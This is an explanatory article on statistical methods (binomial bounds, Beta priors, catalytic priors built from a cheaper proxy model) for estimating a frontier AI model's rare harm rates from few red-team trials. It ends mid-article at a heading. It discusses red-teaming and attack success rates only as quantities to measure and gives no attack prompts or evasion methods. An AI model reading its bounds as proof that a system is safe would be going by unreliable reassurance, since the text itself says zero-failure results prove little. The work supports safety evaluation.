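# Catalytic priors for estimating a frontier AI model's rare harm rates from few red-team trials

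## What a few red-team trials can show about a rare harm

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find prompts that make it produce harmful output. Developers and outside testers do it before and after a model's release, and they increasingly report the share of attacks that succeed. When a harm is common, this rate can be read like any survey result. Rare harms are harder to measure. Frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, refuse most dangerous requests, so a few hundred attempts in a category such as help with poisons can easily produce no harmful output. Each test also costs money and sometimes takes an expert's time. A catalytic prior stabilises the estimate by adding down-weighted synthetic data to the real tests, and a cheaper AI model can supply the predictions used to create those data. Whether the prior is needed depends on how much the real tests can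 show on their own.

### The harm rate and what it belongs to

In a *trial*, a tester gives a model one red-team prompt, and a *judge* (a person or another AI model) scores the output 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. A *harm category* specifies which kind of output counts as harmful, such as harassment or instructions for a weapon. The *harm rate* θ is the probability that the frontier model produces a harmful output in a trial.

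θ depends on the prompts, the judge and the way testers draw outputs, as well as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this point about the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They treat it as an estimate of a population quantity, which testers have to define before the estimate means much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a zero-failure result on one prompt distribution does not bound the rate on another without a further assumption linking the two.

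OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests of a single model on both kinds of prompts. OpenAI first ran the model on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and warned that error rates there do not represent average traffic. It then took de-identified user conversations, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not violate the harassment policy. That is a harm rate of about 0.047%, or 1 in 2,100, for that traffic and that automatic labeller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

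How testers draw outputs matters most when they count the best of many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack method got a single output per prompt and the other got 392. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per output will succeed at least once in 392 outputs 98% of the time. Below, θ means the rate for one output.

Then there are the judge's mistakes. If the judge catches a share TPR of the truly harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

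$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\theta+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta).$$

When violations are rare, most of the outputs a judge flags are false alarms, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If θ is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. When the judge flags nothing, the only possible errors are misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns in the work of transaction-handling agents and reported no defects in one test. No correction formula can recover the true rate from a reported zero; that requires independent human labels. The calculations below assume a perfect judge, so they are optimistic.

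### No failures in 200 trials

Suppose the trials are independent and share the same θ. The probability of x harmful outputs in n trials is then binomial:

$$P(x\mid\theta)=\binom{n}{x}\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}.$$

This expression, as a function of θ with x and n fixed, is the *likelihood*. It peaks at x/n, so 0 failures in 200 trials give an estimate of exactly 0, which is implausible. For those results the likelihood is (1 − θ)²⁰⁰, which falls slowly as θ increases. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get through 200 trials without a failure 82% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1% would do so 13% of the time.

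The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the θ at which a zero-failure result has a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.49% for 200 trials. If θ were above 1.49%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 200 trials would produce no failures. This does not mean that θ has a 95% probability of lying below 1.49%, because assigning a probability to θ requires a prior.

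The "rule of three" approximates the same bound. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients.

A bound of 1.49% is very loose compared with the rates that good models reach. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.047% for harassment. If that is the true rate, a tester who ran 200 prompts from the same traffic would see no violation 91% of the time, and would then report a bound 32 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to 0.047% would take about 6,400 trials in a row without a failure, for this category alone.

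### Priors as imagined trials

Bayesian statistics treats θ as uncertain. A *prior* distribution spreads probability over the possible values of θ before the trials. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the trials. A convenient prior for a rate is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying this density by the binomial likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The parameters a and b therefore act like counts of failures and harmless outputs that the tester had already seen, added to the counts from the real trials.

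There are several standard ways to express ignorance in this form. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every θ the same density; the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more density near 0 and 1. Here is what each makes of 0 failures in 200 trials, with a far more opinionated prior for contrast:

| Prior | Imagined trials | Posterior mean of θ | θ lies below this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
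| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.25% |

When the trials produce no failures, the flat prior's estimate is about twice the Jeffreys prior's, because the flat prior adds one imagined failure and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. With ten real failures, the two priors would give 5.4% and 5.2%, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

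Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that such priors are not really noninformative when the count is zero. Both priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most harm categories and any recent frontier model. Winkler and colleagues propose using existing knowledge instead. In their example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead centre the prior on the old agent's rate of 0.15% and add the judgement that the new rate is 95% likely to be under 0.75%. This gives a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior, equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 imagined patients. The posterior mean is then 0.022%, with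 95% probability on rates below 0.11%.

They also varied the strength of the prior from 1 imagined patient to 5,000, and the 95% limit never rose above 0.4%. This offers only limited reassurance, because every one of those priors has the old agent's rate as its mean, and all of them would be wrong if the new agent were much more dangerous.

Using the upper bound for caution can make the result of a further calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the posterior mean under an expert-informed prior gave 5.3%.

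### How far a zero-failure result moves belief

Kaur's question is by how much a zero-failure result should change anyone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate of half that, on the grounds that a halving is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

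$$\Lambda_0=\left[\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right]^{n}.$$

To get the odds on the elevated rate after the trials, multiply the odds before the trials by Λ₀. For 200 trials and p = 1%, Λ₀ is 0.37, so the odds fall by a factor of 2.7. Λ₀ is 0.90 at p = 0.1% and 0.99 at p = 0.01%, where the trials provide almost no evidence.

The same formula gives the number of trials a tester needs. At a rate of 1%, Kaur gets 138 prompts to cut the odds by a factor of two and 458 for a factor of ten. It takes 299 prompts to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for all three. But the number needed grows about tenfold with every tenfold drop in the rate, so a factor of ten takes 4,602 prompts at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The factor needed depends on the stakes. Someone who starts from even odds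 and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than a needless delay should want a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at a 1% rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

A capped budget therefore limits what testing can show. For 100,000 trials, Kaur puts the boundary near 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds. She doesn't claim that any particular category of harm falls below the boundary, since base rates for the catastrophic ones are largely unmeasured. The boundary depends only mildly on her pair of hypotheses. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the boundary would drop to 0.7 in 100,000.

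Kaur also uses the formula to defend benchmarks against people who think they are nearly worthless. She calculates that at a 1% rate with 520 prompts, a zero-failure result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is correct, but the comparison is a bit odd because a single failure at that rate also counts in the model's favour (the elevated hypothesis predicts about five). Below roughly 0.13%, still with 520 prompts, a single failure becomes the stronger evidence, and it counts against the model. As harms get rarer, the strength of that evidence approaches a factor of two, while a zero-failure result comes to provide almost no evidence.

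Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign still breaks unsafe models 90% of the time but breaks acceptable ones 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. A campaign in which an expert adapts a hundred prompts to the model's answers counts as one trial, not a hundred. Measuring the 90% rate requires a reference model that definitely has the dangerous capability, and Kaur says laboratories almost never report that rate.

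### Repeated samples from one prompt

These numbers assume approximately independent trials, as Kaur says. Real prompt sets tend to come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, and prompts from the same family tend to have the same outcome. The standard correction from survey statistics is the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 200 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones.

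Repeated trials of a single prompt form the tightest cluster of all. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and compliance the next time. A tester short of prompts might therefore run 20 of them ten times each and count 200 trials. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt m its own rate θₘ, the probability that the judge scores an output to that prompt as 1. Repeated samples from the prompt are a binomial experiment about θₘ, so r harmful outputs in n samples update that prompt's Beta(α, β) prior to Beta(α + r, β + n − r). But θ is the average of θₘ over the whole prompt distribution, and repeating the same prompts gives no information about prompts that nobody tried.

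With M prompts and k samples from each, the variance of the measured rate has two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_m)}{M}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\theta_m(1-\theta_m)]}{Mk}.$$

Extra repeats shrink only the second part. In the extreme case, 1% of prompts always make the model fail and the rest never do. Twenty prompts with ten samples each then give exactly as much information as 20 independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is 82%, and if none are seen, the correct upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. Treating the samples as 200 independent trials would give 13% and 1.49% instead.

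Actual models are less extreme but show the same tendency. Longjohn and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 requests from the public JailbreakBench set that it should refuse. When it always chose the most probable next word, it refused 98. When they instead drew 50 random samples per prompt, they estimated that 94 prompts most likely had a refusal probability above 95%, and at least one prompt was almost never refused. Their statistical model treats the prompts as independent and the benchmark as a fixed set, so, as they acknowledge, their conclusions apply only to those 100 prompts.

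*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same verdict all 20 times. The share of prompts with mixed verdicts depended on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdicts on five samples differed for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this variation was noise in the judge.

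*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, shows how much this correlation can reduce the effective sample size. Its 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts and, with a ρ of 0.171, were worth about 1,716 independent responses. ρ could well differ for a rare harm, but whatever its value, the effective number of samples from one prompt can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) demonstrates the same limit for judges. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

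Published results often omit what a reader would need to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported a response worse than a reference refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would encounter.

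### What a cheaper model could offer

A tester who wants to learn about θ should therefore spend the budget on new prompts, but if the harm is rare, the budget will still run out before the trials give a good estimate. The missing information has to come from outside the frontier trials. In the radiology example, it came from data on the old contrast agent. For a new frontier model, it could come from the model's predecessor, from expert judgement, or from a *proxy*, a cheaper AI model whose results stand in for the trials the budget can't cover.

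A proxy is useful because testers can run it on thousands of different prompts in a category and score the outputs with the same judge. If its harm rate is 0.1%, 10,000 trials will produce about ten failures, enough to estimate a usable *proxy rate*, q, as a prediction for that category. Testers can also see from the failures which prompts are dangerous. This helps if a small subset of prompts causes most failures, as happened in the mathematics tests that Kim, Gu and colleagues report in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

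The two models may differ in training, safeguards and capabilities, so q may still differ from θ. For the same reason, we cannot count each of the proxy's thousands of trials as a full trial of the frontier model. The weight we give the proxy greatly affects the estimate. Suppose the proxy's rate is 0.15% and the frontier model has no failures in 200 trials. If the proxy's prediction counts for 28 imagined trials, the posterior mean of θ is 0.018%. If it counts for 1,000, the posterior mean is 0.125%, nearly seven times as high.

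## How a catalytic prior is built

The method grew out of work on the US census. Between 1970 and 1980 the Census Bureau revised its classification of occupations so heavily that researchers could no longer compare occupations across the two censuses. Weidman (1989) describes the Bureau's solution in *Industry and Occupation Imputation*. Recoding millions of old records by hand would have cost too much, so the Bureau recoded a random sample of 127,125 and used it to model which new code a person with a given old code would receive. It then used the models to assign new codes to about 1.7 million other records.

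### Thin data and infinite estimates

Each model was a logistic regression, which gives a yes-or-no outcome y the probability

$$P(y=1\mid x,\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x^{\top}\beta}}.$$

Here x lists a person's covariates (known characteristics such as age and sex), and β contains an intercept and a coefficient for each covariate. The sum xᵀβ is the *log-odds*, log[P/(1 − P)]. For each old code, the statisticians modelled the most common new code against all the others, then the second most common against the rest, and so on. This left few records for the later regressions. Of 202 library workers in the sample, 189 were assigned to a single new code, and the last of the three library regressions had 3 people on one side and 2 on the other. The covariates had 2,304 possible combinations. The industry regressions had between 4 and 3,500 records each, and in the smallest, at least 2,300 of the combinations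 had no record.

Data this thin often produce *separation*, where maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic regression, gives no finite estimate for some coefficient. Maximum likelihood picks the β that makes the observed outcomes most probable. If every woman in a small sample went to the same new code, raising the coefficient for women would always improve the fit, so the estimate would grow without limit. A red-team tester would have the same problem with a regression that has a coefficient for each harm category. In a category with no failures, the best-fitting rate is exactly 0, and its log-odds is minus infinity.

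Dropping covariates would have helped, but the census team needed a model richer than its data could support. Social scientists were going to use the new codes to study differences by sex, race and age, and the imputed codes could not reflect the effect of any variable the model left out.

Its remedy, which Clogg, Rubin and colleagues (1991) later published in *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples*, was to add imaginary people. For a regression with p coefficients, the statisticians spread p imaginary people evenly over all C combinations of covariates. Each combination got sp/C people with y = 1 and (1 − s)p/C people with y = 0, where s is the share of ones in the real sample. With 20 coefficients and 2,304 combinations, that is less than a hundredth of a person per combination, but it gives every combination some of both outcomes, which keeps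 every coefficient estimate finite. Because the imaginary people have the same odds of y = 1 whatever their covariates, they also pull the covariates' coefficients toward zero.

### The recipe

*Catalytic prior distributions with application to generalized linear models* (Huang, Stein and colleagues, 2020) turned this fix into a general method. The *working model* is the model the analyst wants to fit, and the *simpler model* is one that the data can support. In the census, the working model was the regression on all the covariates and the simpler model was the overall share s.

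The name comes from chemistry, where a small amount of a catalyst is enough to set off a reaction that would not happen, or not as well, without it. The synthetic data are likewise supposed to be few compared with the real data, and to matter little once real data are plentiful. The analogy is a bit strained for rare harms, because 200 trials without a failure contain so little information that a useful prior may have to outweigh them. The idea is older than the name. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) traces it to the "imaginary observations" of the statistician I. J. Good.

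Construction takes five steps:

1. Fit the simpler model to the real data. This gives a predictive distribution g\*, the probability of each outcome in a new case.
2. Draw M synthetic sets of covariates, X\*₁ to X\*_M, from a distribution Q that the analyst chooses.
3. For each one, draw a synthetic response Y\*ᵢ from g\*.
4. Work out the likelihood of these M synthetic cases under the *working* model f, and raise it to the power τ/M. This is the catalytic prior.
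5. Multiply it by the likelihood of the n real cases to get the posterior.

In symbols, the prior is

$$\pi(\beta\mid\tau)\;\propto\;\left\{\prod_{i=1}^{M} f(Y_i^{*}\mid X_i^{*},\beta)\right\}^{\tau/M},$$

and the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(Y_i\mid X_i,\beta)\;+\;\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log f(Y_i^{*}\mid X_i^{*},\beta).$$

As the second line shows, the power makes each synthetic case count for τ/M of a real one, so all M together count for τ real cases. With M = 400 and τ = 20, a synthetic trial has a twentieth of the weight of a real trial. Analysts can fix the *prior weight* τ in advance, tune it on the data or give it a prior of its own.

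The analyst appends the M synthetic rows to the dataset, gives each a weight of τ/M, and runs any regression program that accepts weights. The result is the peak of the posterior. Wu, Huang and Li (2024) have released an R package, *catalytic*, that generates the synthetic rows and fits several kinds of model, including the Cox model for survival times. The Cox model leaves the underlying risk over time unspecified, so there is no complete likelihood for the synthetic data. Li and Huang (2024), in *Bayesian Inference on Cox Regression Models Using Catalytic Prior Distributions*, handle this by assuming a constant underlying risk in the synthetic part only.

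For the first step, Huang and colleagues require only that the analyst can fit the simpler model stably to the data. That model can be an overall average, a regression on a few covariates, an equal mixture of two such models, or a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the data. It also doesn't have to be a special case of the working model, so a decision tree could generate the synthetic responses for a linear regression.

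In the second step, resampling whole rows of the real covariates can fail. Two covariates that always move together in the real data will also do so in the synthetic data, so their separate coefficients can't be estimated. By default, Huang and colleagues resample each covariate independently. In red-team data, this would pair attack types with harm categories that no tester had combined, and some pairings may make no sense. For closely related covariates, they suggest resampling the group together. When some categories have very few real cases, they draw half the synthetic values from the real frequencies and half evenly from all categories.

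### What happens as M grows

The synthetic cases are random, so two analysts following the same recipe will get slightly different priors. As M grows the difference disappears. The average of the synthetic log-likelihoods approaches its expected value, and the prior approaches

$$\pi_{\infty}(\beta\mid\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{\tau\,\mathrm{E}\big[\log f(Y^{*}\mid X^{*},\beta)\big]\Big\},$$

where the expectation runs over synthetic covariates from Q and responses from g\*. Huang and colleagues call this the population catalytic prior.

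It has a neat interpretation. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly one distribution predicts data that come from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Write log f as log g\* − log(g\*/f). The first term doesn't involve β, so it drops out of the prior as a constant. The expected value of log(g\*/f) is exactly the divergence of the working model from the simpler one. Therefore

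$$\pi_{\infty}(\beta\mid\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{-\tau\,\mathrm{E}_{X^{*}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(g_{*}(\cdot\mid X^{*})\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid X^{*},\beta)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The prior is highest where the working model's predictions match the simpler model's, and it falls as they diverge, faster for larger τ. Equivalently, the posterior peak is the β that best fits the real data among those whose divergence from the simpler model stays under a limit, which is tighter for larger τ. Because the penalty applies to predictions rather than coefficients, the two models don't need to have the same form.

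For a single harm rate, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)=q\log\frac{q}{\theta}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\theta},$$

where q is the rate that the simpler model predicts. This penalty is quite lopsided when q is small. Take q = 0.15% and τ = 1,000. At a rate ten times higher, 1.5%, the prior's density (on the log-odds scale) is about 1/25,000 of its peak. At a rate ten times lower, 0.015%, it is still about an eighth. A thousand imagined trials at 0.15% contain only 1.5 failures, which is strong evidence against a rate that should produce 15 and weak evidence against one that should produce 0.15. If the frontier model is really much *more* dangerous than the simpler model predicts, then, the prior works hard against the truth.

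The prior also depends on whether the catalytic formula is applied to θ or to its log-odds, because a probability density changes shape when the parameter changes. Logistic regression applies the formula on the log-odds scale, which for a single rate gives a Beta(τq, τ(1 − q)) prior on θ. Using the same formula as a density for θ itself gives Beta(τq + 1, τ(1 − q) + 1), which includes one extra imagined failure. In the earlier example, where a prediction of 0.15% counted for 28 trials, the first prior gives a posterior mean of 0.018% and the second gives 0.45%, about 25 times as high. The peak of the weighted likelihood is at 0.018% either way, and Li and Huang (2024), in *Regularization Using Synthetic Data for High-Dimensional Inference*, prove in general that changing the parameter leaves that peak in the same place. Because posterior means and intervals do depend on the scale, anyone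 who reports them for a rare harm should state which scale was used.

### Fractions instead of random failures

Random 0s and 1s represent a rare event poorly. If the simpler model predicts a harm rate of 0.1% and the analyst draws 400 synthetic responses, there is a 67% chance that none of them is a failure, which leaves the synthetic data with the same defect as the real data. If one is a failure, the synthetic rate is 0.25%, two and a half times the predicted rate.

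Logistic regression offers a way out. The log-likelihood of one case with log-odds η = xᵀβ is

$$y\eta-\log(1+e^{\eta}),$$

which is linear in y. Averaging it over random responses therefore gives the same result as putting the average response in place of y. An analyst can give every synthetic row the response 0.001 and get exactly what infinitely many random draws at those covariates would give. (In software that insists on 0s and 1s, each row becomes two, a failure with 0.1% of the row's weight and a harmless output with 99.9%.) Huang and colleagues show that this works for generalized linear models as a class, a family that includes logistic and ordinary linear regression. The census team had already done it with its fractions of a person.

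In *Catalytic Priors*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a worked example using real data from an evaluation of a San Diego job programme for people eligible for welfare. They fitted one logistic regression to the people assigned to the programme and another to those who were not, with 24 coefficients in total. They gave each of the 400 synthetic people one response per group, equal to the share of that group who found work.

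Fractional responses also help make the prior *proper*, meaning its total probability is finite and can be rescaled to 1. An improper prior can make the posterior improper too, which leaves no average or interval to report. For logistic regression, Huang and colleagues prove that the catalytic prior is proper for any τ above zero if no synthetic covariate is an exact linear combination of the others and every synthetic response lies strictly between 0 and 1. Random 0s and 1s can also satisfy the theorem if the analyst draws several responses for each set of covariates and enough of the sets get both values.

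Fractional responses are enough because they make the log-likelihood of a single case fall in both directions. With response q, it falls at a rate approaching 1 − q as η goes to plus infinity and q as η goes to minus infinity. The first condition guarantees that any large change in β moves some synthetic row's η a long way, so the prior decays toward zero in every direction.

But when q is tiny, the prior density falls very slowly toward low rates. With a single rate, q = 0.1% and τ = 20, the log-odds has to drop by about 35 before the density halves, which means dividing θ by roughly 10¹⁵. So although the theorem holds, the prior does almost nothing to rule out absurdly low rates. The theory in Li and Huang's paper on regularization has a similar weakness. They prove that the estimate exists and is unique whenever the synthetic data are free of separation, however few real cases there are.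 To bound its size, they also assume that the synthetic response probabilities stay between some c and 1 − c. The bound in their proof is proportional to 1/c, so it is 500 times looser for a rate of 0.1% than for a rate of 50%.

Huang, Wang and colleagues advise making the number of synthetic rows, M, at least 400 and at least four times the number of coefficients. The second minimum is mainly to make the prior proper. Guaranteeing that randomness in the synthetic data has no visible effect takes far more rows. In the 2020 paper, a bound for linear regression with yes-or-no covariates implies that a model with 17 coefficients would need about 11 million rows to bring the divergence between the random prior and its limit below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, and extra rows take little compute, so it makes sense to raise M until the answer stops changing.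 M has to grow as the harm gets rarer if the synthetic responses are random 0s and 1s, but not if they are fractional.

### How well it did in simulations

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true coefficients. Each dataset had 30 observations and a logistic regression with 17 coefficients (16 covariates and an intercept). They varied the strength of the effects and the share of covariates that affected the outcome, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters. They measured strength by the error rate of an ideal classifier that knows the true β. They set this rate at 10%, 20% or 30%, with a lower rate meaning stronger effects. They simulated 1,600 datasets for each of the nine settings. Complete separation, in which some combination of the covariates splits the 0s from the 1s perfectly, occurred in 91% to 100% of the datasets, depending on the setting.

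The simpler model was just an overall rate, and M was 400. In one version, Huang and colleagues chose τ by a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new outcomes from a preliminary fit to estimate how well the model would predict with each τ. The main comparison was with a Cauchy prior, a popular default for logistic regression that favors coefficients near zero but allows a few large ones. The results below are for the settings in which half the covariates mattered. Prediction error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, and coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true coefficient.

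| Ideal classifier's error | Datasets with separation | Prediction error: catalytic | Prediction error: Cauchy | Prediction error: maximum likelihood | Coverage: catalytic | Coverage: Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.66 | 1.75 | 2.05 | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 98% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| 30% | 92% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 95.7% | 97.7% |

The bootstrap-tuned catalytic prior had the lowest prediction error in all nine settings. Its lead over the Cauchy prior was larger when effects were weak (34% in the last row) than when they were strong (5% in the first). Maximum likelihood had the highest error in every setting, even though its average excludes the datasets on which the software did not converge. The maximum likelihood intervals were thousands of times wider than the others, too wide to be worth reporting.

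Coverage ranged from about 89% to 96% with the tuned catalytic prior and from 86% to 99% with the Cauchy prior. The catalytic prior came closer to the nominal 95% overall but fell short when effects were strong, as one would expect from a prior that pulls every covariate's coefficient toward zero. A second version, which gave τ its own prior, predicted slightly worse than the tuned one and had coverage as low as 86%.

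The catalytic prior's advantage is mostly in estimating probabilities accurately. Its classification error rate was nearly the same as the Cauchy prior's, and the Cauchy prior had the lower error rate when only a few covariates had strong effects. This matters little for estimating a harm rate, because the tester wants a probability rather than a classification. The catalytic prior also kept its advantage when the working model had the wrong mathematical form, and in a larger regression with 37 coefficients and 60 observations.

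None of this tested rare events. An ideal classifier's error rate can't exceed the frequency of the less common outcome, because always guessing the more common outcome would achieve that rate. An ideal error of 10% or more therefore means that each outcome occurred in at least 10% of cases, which is at least a hundred times as often as a harm with a rate of 0.1%.

One result from Huang and colleagues should not carry over to rare harm rates. They tried simpler models of increasing complexity, and prediction got steadily worse as they added detail. The best was the simplest, a fixed fair coin that ignored the data, which was harmless in their simulations. For a red-team result of no failures in 200 trials, a fair coin with τ = 17 would add 8.5 imagined failures and give an estimate of 3.9%, well above the 1.49% upper bound from the trials alone.

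The overall rate, their usual choice, has the opposite problem. If no trial in any category fails, the census version predicts a rate of exactly zero, every synthetic response is 0, and the prior is no longer proper. The 2020 simulations avoided this by adding the equivalent of half a failure to the observed count. With 0 failures in 200 trials, that predicts 0.5/201, or 0.25%, the same as the Jeffreys prior. The synthetic data would contain no information about the harm beyond the 200 trials and an arbitrary half-failure. Fitting the simpler model to the real trials also uses them twice, once for the prior and once for the likelihood. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that data from an outside AI model avoid this. The recipe allows such data because the simpler model can be a fixed distribution that the analyst brings from elsewhere.

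## Turning a cheaper model's results into synthetic red-team data

A cheaper AI model can supply that outside distribution. For red-team results, this is still a proposal, because researchers have tested the parts separately but no published study appears to have combined them. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, suggesting that an older model's results could serve as a prior when ranking its successor. The paper tested this only on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins, with average success rates between 30% and 75%. A little data from the old versions made early rankings of the new versions more accurate, but too much made the rankings worse than using no prior once trials of the new versions accumulated. The simulations counted every old trial as a full trial, and their success rates were hundreds of times higher than the rate of a rare harm,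 so the result is suggestive at most.

### What the proxy predicts

"The proxy's predictions" could mean the proxy's own measured failure rate, its forecast of what the frontier model will do, or the output of a statistical model that a tester fits to either. Any of the three can supply the rate q for the synthetic data, but each requires different assumptions.

A measured rate comes from the proxy's own trials, with the same prompt distribution and judge as the frontier trials. Using it assumes that the frontier model fails about as often as the proxy. The proxy's rate can be too high because a cheaper model may have weaker safeguards and comply more often. It can also be too low because the cheaper model may comply with a request for, say, weapon instructions but not know enough to produce anything harmful.

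A developer could also use the measured rate of its previous release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT traffic, in 20 categories. Their main method reran real conversations through the new model. They compared it with the naive forecast that each rate would equal the preceding model's. The main method did better in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. So a closely related model's measured rate can be a decent forecast on its own, though a small proxy may be much less closely related to the frontier model.

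Testers can instead use the proxy to forecast the frontier model's behaviour. They show the proxy a prompt, describe the frontier model and ask for the probability that the frontier model's output would be harmful. The average of these probabilities over many prompts is q. The forecast could account for differences between the models that the proxy's own behaviour can't reflect, such as the frontier model's greater knowledge of chemistry. But the proxy needs enough information about the frontier model, and its small probabilities have to be accurate.

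*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence about the first requirement. It compared how well models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, predict whether their own and other models' answers are correct. Models had no consistent advantage in predicting the correctness of their own answers, so an outside model may forecast about as well as the frontier model itself would. These predictions were about correctness, though, and wrong answers are far more common than rare harms.

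A bigger problem is that the proxy's errors can be larger than the small probabilities being estimated. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of five experts simulated by a language model estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. That is good for success rates spread across a wide range, but useless for a harm rate of 0.2%, because even 1.6 points is eight times that rate. Testers also shouldn't base the prior's weight on the proxy's stated confidence. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) cites a finding that 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time.

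Finally, a tester can fit a statistical model to the proxy's results and use its predictions. For example, a logistic regression on harm category and attack type smooths the estimated failure rates in categories where the proxy failed once or never. The tester must also assume that the regression has the right form, for instance that a given attack multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every category.

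A fitted model can also translate between two kinds of measurement. As another point of comparison, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category of disallowed content,

$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta,$$

where x is a model's unsafe rate on deliberately difficult prompts and q is its rate in real traffic. They then put in GPT-5.4's score on the difficult prompts to predict its rate in traffic. Each line had two coefficients and only three earlier models to fit them to, and it assumes that the relationship will hold for the next model. Rerunning real conversations gave better estimates in six of the nine categories.

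The measured rate seems the best default because it needs one assumption, which testers can check on any category where the frontier model fails. A forecast adds the proxy's prediction errors to any real difference between the models. From here on, q is a measured rate.

### An outside source instead of a refitted one

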